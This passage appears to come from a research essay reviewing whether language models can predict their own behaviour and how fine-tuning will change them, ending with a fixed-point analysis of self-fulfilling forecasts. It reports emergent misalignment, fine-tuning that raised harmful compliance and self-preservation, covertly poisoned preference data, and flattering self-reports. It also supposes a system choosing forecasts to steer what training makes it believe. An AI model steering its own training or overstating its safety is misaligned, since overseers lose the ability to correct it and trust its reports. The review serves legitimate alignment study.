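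In the best-known experiment, now fairly old, Binder, Chua and colleagues (*Looking Inward*, 2025) asked GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 70B about answers the models had not yet given. For instance, a model might be given the unfinished sentence "Near the summits of Mount" and have to name the second letter of its continuation without writing the continuation first. If it would have written "Fuji", the right answer is "u". Before fine-tuning, the models were about as accurate as always guessing the most common answer. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour raised its accuracy on new kinds of task from 32.6 to 49.4 percent.

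The researchers then fine-tuned a different model on the same records. If the improvement came only from the records, this second model should have predicted the first as well as the first predicted itself. But GPT-4o predicted Llama 70B's behaviour correctly only 31.8 percent of the time, while Llama predicted its own 48.5 percent of the time. Llama predicted GPT-4o's behaviour 36.6 percent of the time, compared with 49.4 percent for GPT-4o itself. Binder and colleagues concluded that models have some privileged access to facts about themselves. They suggest that a model internally works out its response to the prompt, then reports a property of that response. The method failed for longer outputs, such as when a model had to name the main character of a story it would write.

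A simpler explanation for part of this is that similar models should predict each other well, and a model is most similar to itself. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) controlled for similarity by testing 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random starting point of their training. The study compared each model's answers to questions such as "Is this sentence grammatical?" with the probabilities that the same model and the others assigned to the sentences. A model's answers matched the probabilities of nearly identical models about as well as its own, so the study found no privileged access. However, it didn't train the models to predict themselves, and it asked only about grammar and word choice, so both results could be right.

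*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, calls the evidence for privileged access mixed. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) is more favourable, accepting that models model themselves better than they model other models, but it adds that this doesn't show they are aware of their own processing.

A model facing retraining may also need to know its general tendencies, such as how easily a user can talk it out of a correct answer. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measured such tendencies with nine sets of tests on twelve models from six laboratories, counting the same model with reasoning mode on and off as two. It then asked the models to predict their own rates. When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions correlated with the measured rates at 0.04, where 0 means no relation and 1 would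 be perfect. When they saw the exact test questions, the correlation rose to 0.24.

But asking the same thing about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28, and the average of what other models predicted about themselves gave 0.35. The average measured behaviour of the other models did best, at 0.53, and required no questions about the target model. Larger models were not detectably better at predicting their own tendencies. Asking in the second person did clearly make the answers more flattering. On tests where a high rate is harmful, models estimated their own rates to be about 15 percentage points below those of AI agents in general.

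A system's assurance that misleading documents wouldn't sway it is weak evidence, even about the system as it is today. Training a system to predict itself doesn't seem to fix this. When Blandfort and Pawar gave Llama-3.3-70B the kind of training Binder used, its accuracy on single prompts rose from 45.8 to 73.6 percent, but the correlation for general tendencies rose only from 0.18 to 0.19.

A credence in H is closer to the single-prompt case, because one question can bring it out. But here self-prediction is of little use, since anyone who wants the model's present credence can just ask about H. And if the method works by running a prompt through the model's present weights, as Binder and colleagues suggest, it can't reveal what different weights would produce. (The last step is an inference from their account, which they don't apply to retraining.)

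### Describing a change already made

Binder and colleagues also tested whether a model's self-predictions change when its behaviour does. They fine-tuned the GPT-4o model they had trained to predict itself on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, with no questions about its own behaviour. On prompts where this changed the model's behaviour, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 percent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 percent. Its self-predictions had partly updated, even though it was given no description of the change.

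Models can sometimes describe how training has changed them. According to Song and colleagues, Betley and co-authors (2025) fine-tuned models to behave in particular ways, such as writing insecure code, and found that the models could then say things like "The code I write is insecure", even though the training examples showed the behaviour without describing it. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) produced the effect with about the smallest add-on to a model's weights that the usual method allows, and found that the self-awareness was specific to the subject of the training. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) calls the ability unreliable when models haven't been trained for it.

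It is also unclear what kind of knowledge this is. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses an experiment in which Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned models to make choices that followed randomly chosen preferences. The models could then report those preferences in a separate conversation. Models without this fine-tuning gave answers unrelated to the preferences, so the fine-tuned models couldn't have guessed them from common sense. But the fine-tuning may have stored facts about the preferences along with the preferences themselves. If so, the models would be recalling those facts, much as they recall the capital of France, without observing how they make decisions.

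A stored fact about how training changed its beliefs might be enough for a retrained system. If it can report that training made it much more confident in H, it can check whether the training documents justified the increase and perhaps correct for it.

Researchers are trying to make such reports more dependable. The method in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) begins with many fine-tuned versions of a model whose changes are already known. The researchers use these to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, which makes a fine-tuned version describe how its behaviour has changed. They can then attach it to a version it has never encountered. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026), a follow-up to this line of work, writes the new weights as the old weights plus a difference:

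θᵢ = θ₀ + τᵢ

The adapter is meant to make the model describe the behavioural change that τᵢ produces. τᵢ doesn't exist before training, so an adapter can't produce a forecast. The developers could instead train a copy first, have the copy describe its change, and pass the description to the original. The original would then be reading a report about a very similar system, which wouldn't require any insight into itself.

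### Why reading the documents is a poor substitute

One could forecast the effects of training with less compute by putting some of the training examples in the model's context and seeing how it answers other questions. Models can pick up a pattern from examples in context or by training on them, and the two methods often produce similar answers when the new questions resemble the examples.

A model shown examples in its context and a model fine-tuned on them can behave very differently on other questions. A model fine-tuned on code with security holes may start to behave badly on subjects unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. Putting the same examples in the context doesn't have this effect. The model can treat them as a pattern specific to that conversation and otherwise behave as usual, whereas fine-tuning changes the weights that produce its usual behavior.

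In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) either showed models eight examples of a trait in context or fine-tuned them on fifty, then measured the side effects on other traits. The side effects of the two methods correlated at 0.67 for Qwen3.5-9B-Base, which has had only the first stage of training, but at only 0.16 for the version that its developers had gone on to train as an assistant. Part of the reason may be that fine-tuning undoes some of that later training. Fine-tuning the assistant version on almost any trait moved it back towards the base model, whereas reading a few examples doesn't change its weights.

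For a system in case B, this substitute could be misleading. If the system reasons well, it will stay at 0.6 after reading the documents, whatever fine-tuning on them would do. Its reaction becomes a more misleading forecast as it gets better at discounting a biased source in its context.

### Training a model to forecast its own training

Researchers have also tried to teach models to predict what training on a given set of examples would do to them. The correct answers have to come from actual fine-tuning. For example, researchers fine-tune a copy of the model on slightly bad career advice, then ask it for financial advice, such as how much to invest. The copy might say to put everything into the stock market. The researchers then show the original model some of the career examples, followed by the same investment question, and train it to give the copy's answer. Without this training,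 the original model might refuse to give unethical advice.

The researchers split 100 domains of advice in half. To train the forecaster, they paired training examples from each of the first 50 domains with questions from each of the same 50, giving 2,500 pairs. They then tested it on pairs where the examples, the questions or both came from the other half. Another language model rated the harmfulness of the forecast and real answers from 0 to 100, and the researchers measured the typical gap between the two ratings.

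A forecaster could do fairly well without knowing much about training if, for instance, questions about some subjects draw harmful answers from almost any badly trained model. So the researchers added two comparisons using real answers from fine-tuned copies. One ignored which examples a copy had been trained on, and the other ignored which domain the questions came from. They also tested the untrained model with the training examples in its context.

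With a model of 4 billion parameters, the trained forecaster beat every comparison on all three kinds of test pair. It failed with a model of 0.5 billion parameters, where both comparisons that used real answers did better. This was largely because its forecasts were on the wrong scale, but even when judged by correlation, it lost to the comparison that ignored the training examples. That comparison was almost perfect for the small model because the choice of training examples made hardly any difference to how the copies answered, so there was very little to forecast.

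The researchers then tried domains with no obvious connection, such as how someone apologizes or how many books they read in a year. A 14-billion-parameter forecaster also did well on these, but a person could have guessed some of the links, such as between wanting to be an artist and handling stress through creative activities.

One example shows how a forecast can be wrong. A 4-billion-parameter model that had learned to name places such as Danzig, the former German name of a Polish city, named Poland as the country that suffered most from aggression and Germany as the aggressor. When the model had the examples only in its context, it answered Ukraine and Russia. The trained forecaster answered Belgium and Montenegro.

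The forecaster hasn't been tested on changes that would surprise people, which are the ones a system would most need to be warned about. The researchers tried to produce such changes but couldn't reproduce any in models of up to 14 billion parameters. Anyone who has heard of emergent misalignment could guess that a model trained on bad career advice will also give bad financial advice, so beating these comparisons doesn't mean that the forecaster can beat a person.

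### How well untrained models do

Hunter and colleagues asked models to predict the effects of their own fine-tuning without any special preparation. They chose 24 traits, including risk-taking, flattery and concern for animals, and fine-tuned three models towards each trait separately. Before the fine-tuning, each model had to say whether training on one trait would raise, lower or not affect another. Some versions of the question named and defined the traits, while another showed five of the training examples instead. The models could reason for as long as they liked before answering.

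| Basis of the forecast | Correlation with the actual side effects |
|---|---|
| The model's own forecast | 0.24 |
| Forecast by Claude Opus 5.5, at its best | about 0.35 |
| Telling the model to display the trait, without training | 0.58 |
| Average side effect of training the same model on other traits | 0.58 |
| The same training on the other two models | 0.71 |

The three models forecast their own changes less accurately than an outside model, Claude Opus 5.5, which gave the same forecast for all of them. Its lead was small and it is a much stronger model, so this doesn't show that self-knowledge was useless. But records of other training runs were far more informative than either set of forecasts. Blandfort and Pawar found much the same for present behaviour, where other models' measured rates predicted it better than anything the models said. An AI system trying to predict what a training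 run will do to it should probably ask for the results of similar runs.

Some of the side effects were hard to guess. Fine-tuning on cooperation made all three models more willing to comply with harmful requests, and fine-tuning them to claim sentience increased their tendency towards self-preservation. Each training run was done only once, so some of the measured changes may be due to chance. The experiment measured traits, and nobody seems to have tested whether a model can predict how confident it will later be in a proposition.

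Forecasting is even harder when the content of the training documents contains no clues. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used training sets that shift a model's preferences even though people and language models had screened out anything connected with the preferred item. GPT-4o found nothing suspicious in them. The researchers' forecasting method averages a model's internal activity as it reads the documents, then adds that average back in while the model answers other questions.

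The method predicted some changes in Qwen3-14B much better than others. The model's rate of naming the panda as its favourite animal rose from 13.4 to 30.0 percent after fine-tuning, and the method predicted 25.8 percent. Its preference for Ronald Reagan rose from 9.4 to 98.4 percent, but the method predicted only 22.0 percent. Its preference for New York City fell from 75.8 to 3.4 percent, while the method predicted a rise to 83.0 percent. Wang and colleagues tried a range of strengths for the added activity and reported the best result, so even these predictions weren't blind forecasts.

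Knowing more about a training run doesn't always improve a model's forecast of it. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), language models forecast how far other models' prediction error would fall during training. In one group of runs, Claude Opus 5 typically predicted about two-thirds of the real fall when it could see only the error curve so far, and 2.7 times the real fall when the prompt also said how many times training would repeat the data. Nearly all its explanations mentioned memorization or overfitting, which are real effects of repeated data, but it greatly overestimated their size. GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts improved slightly with the same information.

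### When self-prediction changes the behaviour

Teaching a model to predict its own behaviour requires changing its weights, which may change that behaviour. Binder and colleagues therefore scored their models' predictions against how the models behaved after the training. To measure the size of this change, Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of how much more often each would endorse a behaviour when the endorsing answer was "yes" than when it was "no". This tendency varies a lot between models, so general knowledge of AI systems doesn't help much in predicting it.

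Gemma-4-31B hardly changed, and its predictions correlated almost equally with its old and new behaviour, at 0.94 and 0.95. Qwen2.5-72B changed more, and its predictions correlated more strongly with its old behaviour, as shown in its training records (0.95), than with its behaviour after training (0.85). Blandfort and Pawar say something similar about Llama-3.3-70B, which changed the most, but this seems to conflict with their table, where Llama's predictions fit its new behaviour (0.93) better than its old behaviour (0.74).

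A model can also become easier to predict without gaining self-knowledge. On a test of demographic bias, Llama's self-reports improved by 0.22 after the training. But a forecast based only on other models' behaviour also improved by 0.13, because Llama had become more typical, so only the remaining 0.09 could reflect better self-knowledge.

### Forecasts that help to make themselves true

A forecast can also influence the training it is about. Developers might read it before choosing their documents, or include it in the training data, or leave it in a memory file that the later system will read. (The following examples are illustrations and don't come from published experiments.)

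Let x be the system's forecast of its later credence in H, and let f(x) be the credence it will actually reach if it makes that forecast. The forecast is accurate if

f(x) = x

Mathematicians call such an x a fixed point. Suppose the forecast goes into the training data and pulls the later credence towards itself, so that

f(x) = 0.4 + 0.5x

If the system's credence in H is 0.6 and it forecasts no change, it will end at 0.7. If the developers restore the old weights and the system forecasts 0.7, it will end at 0.75. If they keep repeating this, and the system forecasts the previous result each time, the results will approach 0.8, which is the only accurate forecast. The formula does not depend on whether H is true, so the system can forecast its later credence perfectly and still have no reason to adopt it.

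There may be more than one fixed point. Suppose the developers want to train the system on documents it will accept. If it forecasts a credence in H above 0.5, they use documents that assert H, and its credence ends at 0.95. Otherwise they use documents that deny H, and its credence ends at 0.2. Both 0.95 and 0.2 are then accurate forecasts. The system's present credence is 0.6, so it expects either change to make it less accurate, but no forecast would lead the developers to leave its credence unchanged. Rewarding accurate forecasts would give the system no reason to prefer one outcome to the other. If it did have a preference about what it would later believe, it could choose the forecast that leads to that belief and still be perfectly accurate.

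If the developers instead train against the forecast, lowering the system's credence to 0.2 when it forecasts more than 0.5 and raising it to 0.95 when it doesn't, no forecast can be accurate. This resembles the sentence about an inductor's own later credence that becomes false once the inductor is confident of it. If the later credence is a continuous function f of the forecast, an accurate forecast always exists, because the graph of f must meet the line y = x somewhere between 0 and 1.

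At the other extreme, the later system finds a note giving the forecast and adopts the figure. Then f(x) = x for every x, and any forecast the earlier system writes will come true. If the later system defers to the note as a better-informed opinion, it may be adopting a number that was never based on any evidence about H.

Developers could stop a forecast from affecting the later credence by sealing the forecast until training is over and keeping it out of the training data and the later system's context. An accurate forecast would then show at least some skill at forecasting, but it wouldn't settle whether the system should defer to the later credence. Suppose a system has credence 0.6 in each of 100 claims and correctly predicts in a sealed forecast that training will raise each credence to 0.95. If 95 of the claims turn out to be true, the system should have moved to 0.95 as soon as it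 made the forecast, but if only 60 do, it was right to stay at 0.6, even though the forecast is equally accurate in both cases.
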